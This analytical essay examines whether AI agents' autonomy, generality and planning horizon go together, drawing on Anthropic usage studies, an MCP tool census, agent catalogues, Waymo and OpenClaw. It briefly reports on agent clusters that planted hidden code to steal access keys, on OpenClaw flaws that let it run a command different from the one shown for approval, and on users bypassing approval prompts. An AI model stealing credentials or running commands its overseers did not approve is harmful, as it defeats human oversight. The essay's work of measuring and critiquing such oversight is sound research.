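An agent that sends meeting reminders has a short plan and a narrow range of tasks, but it scores much higher on autonomy than one that deploys software fixes. The reminder agent can run unattended because the job is predictable and a mistake does little harm. Retrieving a patient's records may be just as simple, but someone has usually asked for them and is waiting. In these examples, autonomy seems to depend more on what starts the job and how much a mistake would matter than on how complex the job is.

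The table can't show how common this is, because Anthropic picked these clusters as examples of high autonomy or high risk. It didn't publish average autonomy scores by level of complexity, so the main result, 87% against 67%, is only about human involvement. Some clusters score high on both autonomy and risk, including one in which agents planted hidden code to steal access keys (8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk). Anthropic believes many of these are security tests.

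### Counting calls instead of sessions

Anthropic can't group API calls into sessions, so it doesn't know whether a call came from a short workflow or a long one. A random sample of calls also overrepresents long workflows. An agent that makes 200 calls to edit files is 200 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that makes a single call.

This could even reverse the main result. Suppose there are ten sessions on complex tasks. A person supervises nine of them, which have 40 calls each, and nobody supervises the tenth, which has 180. A person is then involved in 67% of the calls (360 of 540), even though 90% of the sessions are supervised. For simple tasks, Anthropic's figure is 87% of calls, which is also 87% of sessions if they all have the same number of calls. People could therefore supervise complex sessions slightly more often than simple ones and the percentages of calls would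 still match Anthropic's.

The sample is also weighted towards programming, with software engineering accounting for nearly half of the calls and no other field for more than a few percent. Code is easy to check, so programmers can safely leave an agent alone on a hard problem. Anthropic points out that work in law, medicine or finance may be much harder to check. Complex tasks in those fields might get more supervision than simple ones, and an average dominated by software would hide this.

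Anthropic also could not separate real use from tests. It gives finding zero-day exploits (attacks on software flaws that the software's makers don't know about) as an example of a high-complexity task. Evaluations of that ability may well run without a person, and several of them could lower the recorded human involvement on complex tasks even if customers supervise their agents as before. A customer's staff may also review an agent's work after it leaves the API, where Anthropic can't see them.

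### Scoring by a language model

Anthropic used Claude as the judge, which allowed it to score almost a million calls without employees reading customers' data. For autonomy and risk, it relied on Claude's general judgement and set no strict criteria for each score. This lets Claude consider features nobody had anticipated, but it makes individual scores hard to interpret. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

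Claude also sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, although Anthropic's manual check found that it was nearly always right when it reported no involvement. Many records contain text by people who aren't directing the agent, such as the author of a message that the agent is moderating. The figures of 87% and 67% are therefore upper limits on human involvement, not counting any later review that wasn't visible to Claude.

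If Claude makes this mistake equally often on simple and complex tasks, the real gap is larger than the published one. For example, if it misses a quarter of the calls with no person involved, the true share of such calls is about 17% on simple tasks rather than 13%, and 44% on complex tasks rather than 33%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 27. But moderating messages is fairly simple, so the mistake may be more common on simple tasks, which would exaggerate the gap. The mistake would explain the whole gap only if Claude missed about 60% of these calls on simple tasks and none on complex ones. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference in error rates could explain part of the gap.

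A more serious problem is that the same model, Claude, assigns all the scores. Technical language in a record could raise its estimates of both complexity and autonomy. Anthropic describes the zero-day example as "autonomously finding zero-day exploits", which includes autonomy in an example of complexity. If Claude also counts working alone as part of complexity, some of the relation between complexity and autonomy comes from the scoring.

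Averaging over a million calls doesn't remove this bias, because a shared impression affects the average as much as it affects each call, while random mistakes largely cancel out in a large cluster. To test for it, people could score a sample of calls, with one group judging only complexity and another only autonomy, and check whether the two scores are still related. Privacy rules prevent Anthropic from doing this with most customer records, but it can inspect some internal data.

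### Autonomy and human working time

Goal complexity is only a proxy for planning horizon. The January 2026 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) scores autonomy and human working time, a standard measure of horizon, separately. It uses about a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need for each task without AI, and rated its own autonomy from 1 to 5.

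Autonomy in the Economic Index means how far the user leaves decisions to Claude. Appel and colleagues give the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. Claude does the whole job by itself but has few decisions to make, so autonomy is low. A routine system check might score low for the same reason, although such checks scored 8.0 out of 10 in the study of agents. The two studies use the same word and the same model as judge, but they measure partly different things.

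Before using the scores, Appel and colleagues compared Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations that they had permission to read. For the API, they used internal and artificial data. They found Claude rated autonomy and time much better when it reasoned in writing before answering. They describe the measures as accurate in direction but not exact.

The January edition does not report a correlation between autonomy and human working time, but one comparison between types of request, in its chapter on the new measures, suggests a weak relation. Requests for help with software would take a professional an average of 3.3 hours, and requests about managing everyday life 1.8 hours, but both average 3.5 for autonomy. The averages for all Claude.ai conversations are 3.1 hours and 3.4 for autonomy. Two types of request are too few to establish a pattern.

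Other comparisons in the January edition, using larger units such as platforms and countries, suggest instead that longer tasks go with more autonomy. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude.ai conversations involved longer tasks than API records (3.1 hours against 1.7) and gave Claude more autonomy on average. But each API record contains only one request and response, so the estimate may cover only part of a longer job. In countries that use Claude more per person, users tend to give it shorter tasks and less autonomy. This hints at a positive correlation between task length and autonomy across countries but doesn't prove one, because two traits can both fall as a third rises without being correlated with each other. A positive correlation is guaranteed only if the squares of their correlations with the third add up to more than 1. Across US states, neither task length nor autonomy had a statistically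 significant relation with usage.

Anthropic plotted autonomy against the years of education needed to understand the user's request, a measure of difficulty. It did this for tasks from O*NET, a US database of the tasks that make up each occupation. Claude.ai users gave Claude slightly more autonomy on tasks that required more education. Autonomy was lower on the API than on Claude.ai at every level of education.

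The same edition gives a reason for people to stay involved in long tasks. On the API, Claude succeeded at around 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour, but about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. On Claude.ai, the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because users could split the work into smaller steps and correct mistakes. People choose which tasks to bring to each service, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

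Anyone could use the public data to calculate the missing correlation between autonomy and human working time across tasks. According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), the files list the mean of each for every O*NET task and category of request. They don't pair the two scores for individual conversations, so the correlation would apply only to averages. It would not show, for example, whether among people who ask Claude to fix software, those with longer jobs give it more autonomy.

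Later editions don't fill this gap. According to the March edition, average autonomy on Claude.ai rose between November 2025 and February 2026, while human working time fell by about two minutes. The drop is tiny, and Anthropic links the simpler mix of tasks to an influx of casual users.

The June edition reports a strong correlation between autonomy and length, but it uses a different measure of length, the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model reads and writes. Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations by what Claude produced, such as a translation, a report or a website. Across these types of output, average autonomy and median token use had a correlation of 0.68. Building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation. Token use indicates how much computing a job took, not how long a person would need for it.

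A correlation between averages can also be much stronger than the correlation between individual conversations. Suppose the type of output explains 10% of the variation in autonomy and 10% of the variation in token use, and autonomy and token use are unrelated among conversations with the same type of output. The correlation across all conversations would then be only about 0.07.

The June edition also has evidence that people stay involved when Claude does more. Anthropic compared work conversations about tasks from the highest-paid third of occupations with those from the lowest-paid third. In the highest-paid group, Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn, but users took 1.53 times as many turns.

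### Why a link between tasks may not hold between products

Even a reliable relation between complex tasks and low supervision would not show that products for complex tasks are more autonomous. The sign can differ within and between products, as in this example of two imaginary products that each carry out 100 tasks:

| | Simple tasks | Supervised | Complex tasks | Supervised | All tasks supervised |
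|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 60 | 85% | 40 | 55% | 73% |
| Product B | 40 | 90% | 60 | 75% | 81% |
| Both | 100 | 87% | 100 | 67% | 77% |

The bottom row has the same 87% and 67% as Anthropic's API records, and within each product, people supervise complex tasks less than simple ones. But Product B does more of the complex work and is also supervised more closely, so a catalogue with one row per product would show complexity going with less autonomy.

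This could easily happen. A company that sells an agent for difficult legal work might require more approvals than one that sells a scheduling assistant. Customers of both might still let their longest jobs run with fewer checks, because they get tired of approving each step.

One correlation in Anthropic's data changes direction depending on whether countries or US states are compared. In the January edition, countries whose users wrote more sophisticated requests had lower success rates, while US states with more sophisticated requests had higher ones. The correlation across states disappeared after Anthropic controlled for other factors, but a researcher with only the state data could have drawn the wrong conclusion about countries.

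Products also affect autonomy when the task stays the same. In the June edition, Anthropic found that autonomy was 0.37 points higher on the five-point scale in Claude Code than in its chat application and Cowork, another of its agent products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest from a different mix of outputs. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. The autonomy gap was still 0.26 points when both sides used Claude Sonnet, so a more capable model doesn't explain all of it.

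None of these records measure how general a product is, because each covers a single call or conversation rather than the range of tasks the product handles. But Anthropic leaves out clusters with too few customers, so it can count the customers behind each cluster. It could therefore calculate the average complexity and human involvement of each customer's calls, and count the kinds of task they cover. The result would be closer to one row per product, although a customer that runs several agents would still appear as one row.

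## Do general-purpose tools also give agents more power to act?

The tools an agent connects to are a better guide to its generality than records of single calls or conversations. A web browser lets an agent use almost any online service, while a train timetable tool only lets it look up train times. Tools also differ in their power to act, meaning whether they can change things outside the model or only read them.

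*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines both properties in a census of 177,436 tools, carried out for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. All the tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that most enterprise platforms in the AI Agent Index support. Developers offer tools through MCP by publishing a server, a small program that might contain one tool for reading a calendar and another for adding events.

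Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, for servers created between November 2024, when the protocol came out, and February 2026. Stein then removed duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools, which left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates. For 3,854 of these, Stein found monthly download counts in NPM and PyPI, two registries from which developers install software.

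### Two ways to classify a tool

Stein first classifies tools by their direct impact. Perception tools read or search for data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email.

The other classification is by generality, which here depends on the environment that the tool opens up. A constrained environment is a particular service or database. An unconstrained one is something like the open web or a whole computer, and Stein calls tools for these environments general-purpose. Stein gives an example of each combination:

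| | Constrained environment | General-purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search for tickets on Ticketmaster | Search the internet with DuckDuckGo |
| Reasoning | Reason through biomedical research questions | Check the accessibility of any website |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency with Coinbase | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

Power to act and generality are therefore separable in principle.

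Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the impact of each tool. It labelled generality once per server, because the tools on one server usually work in the same environment. People with degrees in machine learning then labelled samples without seeing Claude's labels. Their labels matched Claude's 81% of the time for impact and 72% for generality. After correcting for chance, agreement was 0.7 for impact but only 0.3 for generality, so the generality labels are much less reliable.

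### The joint result

Stein found that 94% of general-purpose downloads involved the ability to act. Perception tools were mostly narrow, with 95% of their downloads in constrained environments. Over the whole period, action tools made up 64.8% of downloads and general-purpose tools 45.4%. If all these shares count downloads in the same way, they imply the following breakdown:

| Share of all downloads | Action | Perception or reasoning | Total |
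|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 42.7% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Constrained | 22.1% | 32.5% | 54.6% |
| Total | 64.8% | 35.2% | 100% |

About 40% of downloads of constrained tools are for tools that can act, compared with 94% of downloads of general-purpose tools. Generality and power to act are fairly strongly correlated, at about 0.56.

The 94% could mean that a server has at least one action tool, not that 94% of the tool downloads were for action tools. But the other figures suggest that the share of downloads is not much lower. General-purpose perception tools account for only about 1.6% of all downloads (5% of 31.7%), and reasoning tools of every kind for 3.3%. Even if every reasoning tool were general-purpose, about 89% of general-purpose downloads would still be for action tools.

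Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. General-purpose tools also rose, from 41% to 50% of downloads. They stayed at about 21% of published servers, so the increase came from what developers chose to download.

The link was probably weaker at the start. In November 2024, action tools made up 27% of downloads and general-purpose tools 41%, so at most two thirds of general-purpose downloads could have been for action tools. According to Stein, early downloads were mainly of perception and reasoning tools. Tools for particular programs drove the first rise in action tools, and tools for controlling browsers and computers drove the later rise.

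The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a blog post about the census, gives slightly different figures: 24% for the starting share of action tools and 95% for the share of general-purpose downloads that can act. Neither text explains the differences, but the post is probably based on an earlier version of the data. It reports over 1,200 servers that can make payments in January 2026, whereas the paper reports 1,578 in February, and several of its other percentages differ by a point or two. The differences hardly matter here, since using 95% would only raise the correlation from 0.56 to 0.58.

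### Overlapping definitions

Part of the correlation follows from how Stein defined generality and direct impact. The instructions to Claude for generality list four examples of an unconstrained environment: computer use, browser automation, web scraping and generic access to files. The instructions for direct impact also list three of these as examples of action, under the names computer control, website automation and file operations. The exception is web scraping, which only reads data.

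A tool that controls a browser can click "buy" as well as open a page, so we learn little from finding that such tools are both general and able to act. The file category is less clear-cut. Stein elsewhere gives reading a file as an example of perception, but the instructions put all file operations under action, so Claude could reasonably have labelled it that way.

The definitions only partly determine the result. They allow for general-purpose tools that just read, such as web search, and at least a third of general-purpose downloads in November 2024 must have been for tools that couldn't act. The later popularity of browser automation therefore also contributed. O'Reilly's *MCP in Practice* suggests that browser automation is popular because many services have no usable interface for programs, so agents have to use the website as a person would.

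A different classification could produce a different correlation. Stein adapted the categories from *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts. One of NIST's two schemes classifies agents by their write access and by whether their environment is trusted. It lists "deep research" agents as read-only in an untrusted environment, and gives a coding agent in a trusted repository as an example of full write access. Under this scheme, a coding agent can have great power to act without being exposed to the open web.

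Developers' own labels are another possible source of evidence. MCP has separate labels for whether a tool only reads and whether it deals with an open-ended range of outside things ("open-world"). Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the labels of 98,291 tools in the official registry. The most common combination, on 39.9% of the tools, included read-only and open-world, which seems to contradict Stein's result. But about nine in ten of the tools with that combination came from a single publisher. Among other publishers' tools, only 7.3% had the combination, and 47.2% had no labels at all. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools from randomly chosen servers had no labels.

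Filling in missing labels with a default can create a correlation between tools' ability to modify their environment and their being open-world. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog, software should assume that an unlabelled tool has both properties. Suppose half of the labelled tools can modify their environment and half are open-world, with no relation between the two. Applying the default to the 47.2% of tools without labels would then produce a correlation of about 0.32 across all the tools.

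### Downloads and a few popular servers

A download shows that someone installed a server, not that an agent used it. Stein's counts include repeat installations on new virtual machines but leave out cached copies, remotely hosted servers and the ready-made connectors in chat applications. Stein suggests that the counts may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

Each installation also counts as one use of every tool on the server. Installing a browser server with 20 tools to take a single screenshot adds 20 tool downloads, perhaps most of them for tools that can act. Servers with many tools therefore influence the result more than servers with few.

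The top 13 servers account for 79% of NPM downloads, and another 13 for 43% of PyPI downloads, so the correlation is sensitive to how individual servers are labeled, as Stein acknowledges. Suppose one browser server had a fifth of all downloads and all of its tools could act. Changing its label from general-purpose to constrained would reduce the correlation from 0.56 to 0.30. People and Claude often disagreed about generality, so such an error is plausible.

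### Power to act is not autonomy

A tool that can transfer money gives an agent power, but the agent has little autonomy if a person approves every transfer. Stein also makes this distinction, explaining that autonomy depends on how someone configures the agent and not on its tools. But Stein's chart of payment tools uses the term "autonomy levels" for categories that rank power. The lowest level is viewing payment information, followed by creating a payment link, paying via a company such as Stripe, and making a payment directly. Like the Index's combined field for autonomy and planning, the term could mislead readers about what is being measured.

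The application that connects to a tool usually determines whether a person has to approve its use. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined the code of 1,723 open-source applications that use MCP tools and found that 37.2% make the user approve a tool call before it runs, while the rest have no such step. For example, NextChat passes the model's request straight to the tool, while ChatMCP first shows a dialog that the user has to accept. The same payment tool would therefore give an agent much more autonomy in NextChat than in ChatMCP.

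Many applications without an approval step still let users choose in advance which servers or tools the model can use. Only 20% have neither this control nor an approval step. Approval steps can also provide less control than they appear to, since some applications let users approve a tool permanently.

More power to act can lead to less autonomy. The Model Context Protocol blog describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of tool labels. For example, an application might run a trusted read-only tool automatically but ask before a tool deletes files. If an application asked for approval before every action but not before other tool calls, and tool calls followed the same pattern as Stein's downloads, the user would have to approve 94% of general-purpose calls and about 40% of constrained ones. Generality would still have a correlation of 0.56 with power to act, but its correlation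 with autonomy would be −0.56.

According to the same blog, however, developers of highly autonomous agents often see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing instead. Their agents could combine general-purpose tools, wide powers within the sandbox and very little supervision. The overall correlation between power and autonomy depends on how common each approach is, which a census of tools can't show.

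Majeed and colleagues have the data to test more directly whether generality and autonomy go together. They labelled 59.5% of the applications as general-purpose and the rest as specific to a field, such as software development or finance, but they did not report how often each group requires approval. With about 1,700 applications, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.07. The result would apply only to open-source applications, and to the approval steps in their code rather than how people use them.

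### From tools to agents

The generality of a tool is also different from the generality of the agent that uses it. A company might give an agent a browser only to check one supplier's prices, so the agent would be very narrow even though its tool is general-purpose. Another agent might handle most of an office's work by combining constrained tools for email, accounts, travel and personnel records.

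Most tools in a larger collection can't carry out a whole work task by themselves. *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by the AI company Cohere, covers 696,291 tools gathered from 123,069 server listings in May 2026. Cohere compared them with O*NET, the US database of work tasks, and used a language model to classify whether each tool could carry out a whole task rather than provide information or handle one step. Only 2.6% met that standard. Cohere sorted the remaining tools that describe some kind of work into 1,136 categories, of which 693 cover only part of an O*NET task.

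Cohere did not classify tools by environment or by whether they can change things, so its collection can't confirm or refute Stein's correlation. The collection does suggest that an agent's range and the length of the work it can carry out depend heavily on how it combines tools. Stein similarly attributes an agent's ability to pursue complex goals to its model and memory, not its tools, so the census doesn't measure planning horizon.

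Records of which tools people connect to the same agent would help. *MCP-Eco* (2026) contains 9,200 declarations of the servers that software projects have configured, including which ones they use together. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) sorts 953,172 tools into 58,915 distinct capabilities. Researchers could combine the two to count the capabilities available to each project, as a measure of generality. They could then check each project's code for approval steps, which would give them data on both generality and autonomy for the same projects.

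## Which deployed systems are high on one dimension and low on another?

Counting capabilities and approval steps across thousands of projects would show how often autonomy and generality occur together. A single agent that is high on only one of them shows that they don't always occur together, but not how often they do. If 40 out of 100 deployed agents were high on both traits, 40 were low on both, 10 were high only on autonomy, and 10 were high only on generality, the correlation between the traits would be 0.6 despite the 20 exceptions.

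### Four profiles

In their 2025 preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems on their scales from 0 to 5 and call the results "agentic profiles". The systems are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 as a plain chatbot; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a browser; and Waymo's driverless cars.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
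| AlphaGo | 3: chooses its own moves, but people start and end games and handle technical problems | 1: affects only a simulated game | 2: one goal, winning, through a complex sequence of moves | 1: only Go |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2: writes answers alone, but a person starts each task and checks the output | 2: affects the world only through people who read its answers | 3: handles complicated requests, but can't reason its way through the most complex | 3: information, advice, translation and more |
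| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision | 3: acts mostly through people, but can also operate software | 4: coordinates several objectives over longer sequences | 3: language, computer operation and analysis |
| Waymo | 4: drives without human control, but may ask for help in unusual cases | 4: acts on the physical world, often irreversibly | 4: plans routes, avoids obstacles, obeys traffic rules, and balances safety, speed and comfort | 2: only driving and navigation |

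The Living Library, a website about innovation in governance, reproduces the paper's abstract with slight rewording. That version has the same four dimensions and also uses them to build profiles.

Of the four systems Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose to illustrate their scheme, Waymo has the highest autonomy but the second-lowest generality. ChatGPT-3.5 has the lowest autonomy but ties with Claude for the highest generality. Across the four, autonomy has a rank correlation of −0.5 with generality and +0.5 with goal complexity. These correlations are weak evidence about AI systems in general, because the four were chosen as illustrations.

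The correlations also depend heavily on single ratings. AlphaGo gets only 3 for autonomy, partly because people have to start its games, but Waymo gets 4 even though a passenger has to order each ride. If AlphaGo also got 4, the correlation between autonomy and generality would go from −0.5 to −0.89.

AlphaGo also shows why goal complexity is a poor substitute for planning horizon. It looks many moves ahead in a game that can last for hours, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 answers one message at a time, so most people would say that AlphaGo has the longer planning horizon. But AlphaGo gets the lower rating for goal complexity, a 2, because all its moves serve a single goal. Elsewhere in the preprint, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo's superhuman play as an example of what goal complexity makes possible, which is hard to reconcile with that rating.

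### Waymo: high autonomy, narrow scope

Waymo is the clearest case of high autonomy without generality. It provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Its cars can only drive, and only on some roads. Waymo operates in 13 areas of the US and had allowed freeway driving in only five of them before it paused freeway trips (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

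In November 2026, California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, but it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

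The same cars therefore have different levels of autonomy on different roads. Driving with a specialist who must be ready to take over corresponds to level 2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, while driverless service on city streets corresponds to level 4. California's decision is also an example of limiting one trait without the other, since it reduced the range of roads the cars could use but not their autonomy on city streets.

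Some experts would dispute the high autonomy rating. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that "It is not autonomous driving" because people work behind the scenes, including remote staff who can help when a car runs into problems. This is a good argument against giving Waymo a 5, which would mean that it needs no oversight. But a 4 only requires a system to do everything by itself in certain circumstances, with people overseeing it outside them.

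Waymo's level on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale of user roles depends on who counts as the user. A passenger who does nothing during the ride is an observer, which makes the car L5. If the remote staff are the users, L4 fits better, because the car contacts them only when something blocks it.

Level 4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale also requires a system to perform "all tasks" in those circumstances. For Waymo, "all tasks" has to mean all driving tasks. If it meant everything a person might want done, no narrow system could be highly autonomous, and autonomy and generality would be correlated by definition.

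Waymo's planning horizon is harder to judge because it depends on the measure. For a 20-minute ride, running time and human working time are both about 20 minutes, since a human driver would take roughly as long. But the car makes a huge number of small steering and braking decisions during the ride, so its horizon looks very long if each decision counts as a step.

None of these numbers measures planning depth. An hour's drive involves more turns than a ten-minute one, but most decisions depend on the traffic at that moment, not on what the car did half an hour earlier. A car that misses a turn can find a new route. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rating of 4 for goal complexity reflects how many things the car has to balance at once, which can be just as hard on a short trip.

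### A general chatbot and a specialised lawyer

Unlike Waymo, a general chatbot that answers one message at a time covers many subjects but has little autonomy, because the user decides what happens after each answer. The version of ChatGPT-3.5 that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated had no tools, so it wasn't really an agent. Today's ChatGPT can search the web and run code, but the AI Agent Index still puts regular chat at L1.

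That level applies only to this use of a chatbot. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* points out that the same chat interface may also act on the web (L4), and that users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

Good examples of specialised agents that do long tasks are harder to find. The AI Agent Index left out domain-specific agents, but its list of candidates includes several, such as Harvey, an agent for lawyers. *AI 50*, an overview of AI companies by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes Harvey as able to handle entire legal workflows, from reviewing documents to predicting case outcomes. It compares this to the work a team of junior lawyers would normally do.

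If that is accurate, Harvey works in a narrow field and does work that would take people a long time. But venture capital firms have an interest in making AI companies sound impressive, and the description doesn't include how long Harvey runs. The work could also consist of many short, separate tasks, such as reviewing one contract after another.

Harvey's autonomy is unclear too, because a lawyer might check its work after every stage or only at the end. Even its generality is debatable. Law is a single field, but drafting, negotiating and predicting case outcomes require quite different abilities, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale accounts for such differences.

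Pan and colleagues describe an agent that moves code to new versions of Spark. It is a better example of a specialised agent with high autonomy, but they do not report how long the same work would take a person.

### OpenClaw: high on all three?

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The developer Peter Steinberger released the first version in November 2025 as a weekend project. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 3 million monthly users by April 2026.

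ASTELD is a scheme for classifying agent platforms, and its name is an acronym of its six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, level of autonomy and deployment. Li and colleagues apply it to OpenClaw and seven other platforms. Three of the axes look relevant to autonomy, generality or planning horizon:

| Platform | Main use | Autonomy | Tool integration | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
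| OpenClaw | Personal assistant | L2/L4 | Plugin marketplace | Single-agent loop |
| Hermes | Personal agent on a server | L3/L4 | MCP | Single-agent loop |
| AutoGPT | Autonomous research | L4 | Plugin marketplace | Single-agent loop, moving to event-driven pipeline |
| CrewAI | Collaboration between agents | L3 | MCP | Conversation between agents |
| LangGraph | Complex workflows | L2–L3 | MCP | Graph of states |
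| n8n | Workflow automation | L3 | Ready-made connectors | Event-driven pipeline |
| Dify | AI applications for businesses | L3 | MCP | Event-driven pipeline |
| AutoGen / Microsoft Agent Framework | Research collaboration | L3–L4 | Ready-made connectors | Conversation between agents |

Only the autonomy axis matches one of the three traits. The tool integration axis describes how an agent finds and connects to its tools, not how many kinds of work those tools allow. An agent whose only tool is a preinstalled web browser could be more general than one with a hundred accounting plugins. The execution axis describes how the computation is organised, and a single-agent loop can finish in ten seconds or run all night.

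Li and colleagues' autonomy levels also differ from those in the AI Agent Index, although both use the labels L1 to L5. Li and colleagues adapted their levels from a scale by Interface EU. At their L2, a person approves each action. At L3, the agent works within a predefined scope, and at L4, it breaks down complex goals and carries them out from start to finish. At L5, it operates continuously without human oversight.

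These definitions mix the other traits into the autonomy score, because L3 refers to scope and L4 to goal complexity. An agent that works unattended but only within a predefined workflow may get just L3. Li and colleagues rate n8n L3, while the AI Agent Index lists it among the platforms whose agents can run without any human involvement. The ASTELD scale therefore makes it harder for a narrow agent to count as highly autonomous, which could make autonomy and generality look more closely related than they are.

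When a platform spans several categories, Li and colleagues choose the one that best represents its "default or most typical use". If common uses differ too much, they give a range or show a transition, as with AutoGPT's execution. A single category can be a problem for OpenClaw, because its default and typical uses may differ. Its designers intended people to approve actions such as running commands and deleting files (L2), but users can choose "allow always", and many do, which in practice makes the agent L4.

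Li and colleagues cite a Microsoft security assessment for how many users do this, but they write "the majority" in the text and only "many" in a note to their table. If it is a majority, typical use is L4. The approval step also affects whether OpenClaw counts as an autonomous agent at all. Their definition requires a system that can act without approval for every step, so a version of OpenClaw that always asked for approval would not meet it.

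Even users who leave approvals on may have less control than they think. Li and colleagues describe security flaws that allowed OpenClaw to run a different command from the one shown on the approval screen.

OpenClaw's generality is probably high, although ASTELD has no score for it. OpenClaw can run commands, edit files and contact online services, and its marketplace had more than 40,000 add-on skills by April 2026. No user has all of these skills installed, but someone who only wants help with email has the same basic tools as someone who wants software written.

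The evidence that OpenClaw has a long planning horizon is weaker. By default, it has no limit on how many steps it can take, and it keeps memory files between sessions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that memory helps an agent pursue goals over time. But an agent with no step limit might still finish most of its jobs in five steps, and Li and colleagues don't report how long OpenClaw's jobs typically take, or how long they would take a human. OpenClaw with "allow always" switched on is therefore a good candidate for a system high on all three traits, though this has not been proven.

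OpenClaw's classification may also be out of date, because Li and colleagues analysed the March 2026 version. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, describes an August release that contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted, including changes to its security and automation features. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) lists more updates to automations.

### The eight combinations

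Rating each of the three traits as high or low gives eight combinations. In the table below, high autonomy means that people rarely or never step in during a task. High generality means that the system works in several fields that require different abilities. A long horizon means that the system does connected work that would take a person at least several hours. Horizon is not measured here by the number of steps a system takes before a person intervenes, because that number also measures autonomy.

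| Autonomy | Generality | Horizon | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Long | OpenClaw with "allow always" | Candidate |
| High | High | Short | Comet doing errands on the web | Fair |
| High | Low | Long | The Spark migration agent | Candidate |
| High | Low | Short | Waymo on city streets | Good |
| Low | High | Long | OpenClaw with approvals on | Candidate |
| Low | High | Short | ChatGPT, one question at a time | Good |
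| Low | Low | Long | Harvey, if lawyers approve each stage | No good example |
| Low | Low | Short | An agent that retrieves a patient's records on request | Good |

"Candidate" means the system seems to fit on autonomy and generality, but there is no published figure for how long its tasks would take a person. Comet's errands are probably short, but nobody has measured them, so the evidence for it is only fair.

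Among systems with a short planning horizon, every combination of high or low autonomy with high or low generality has at least a fair example. No combination has a good example with a long horizon, probably more because data is missing than because such systems don't exist. METR's tests show that agents can complete software tasks that take people many hours, but catalogues and surveys rarely record how long a particular product's tasks would take a person.

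Some systems would also move if the definitions changed. If goal complexity replaced planning horizon, Waymo would move from the short row to the long one because its goal complexity is rated 4. OpenClaw appears twice because users can change its autonomy with a setting while its tools stay the same.

The table can't show how common each combination is. One row might describe thousands of products and another only one. The frequencies also depend on whether we count products or tasks, since Waymo would count as one product but as more than half a million tasks a week.

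### Do cars belong in the comparison?

Waymo may be a misleading example because driverless cars and language-model agents are different kinds of system. A driverless car does a fixed job in the physical world, while a language-model agent usually works through software and can take on new tasks when someone gives it new instructions. Waymo would fail the AI Agent Index's test of general purpose, and it doesn't use tools the way a deployed agent like OpenClaw does.

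Mixing the two populations could also hide a real correlation. Suppose a sample has 90 language-model agents, with a correlation of 0.5 between autonomy and generality, and ten cars. The cars are, on average, two standard deviations more autonomous and two standard deviations less general than the agents, with the same spread on each trait but no correlation between the traits. The correlation across all 100 systems is then about 0.07.

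This is a good reason to leave cars out of a correlation for language-model agents, but Waymo still shows that autonomy and generality are separable in AI systems, because a single case from any population is enough to show that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also designed their scales to compare very different kinds of system, which is useful to a regulator whose rules cover both cars and software.

The two traits also come apart among language-model systems alone, as the contrast between ChatGPT and the agents that send meeting reminders shows.

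## Have the three risen together over time?

Autonomy and generality can both rise from one year to the next even if some individual systems have much of one and little of the other. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page for 2025 lists as its first key finding that agent releases are accelerating, "with autonomy levels rising in parallel".

### Release dates in a single snapshot

As support, the page notes that developers released 24 of the 30 agents, or gave them major agentic updates, in 2024 or 2025. It also cites the high autonomy grades of browser agents and the higher grades that enterprise agents get once deployed. None of this compares autonomy at two dates. An enterprise agent moves from design to deployment when a customer finishes building it, so its higher grade doesn't show that autonomy has risen over the years.

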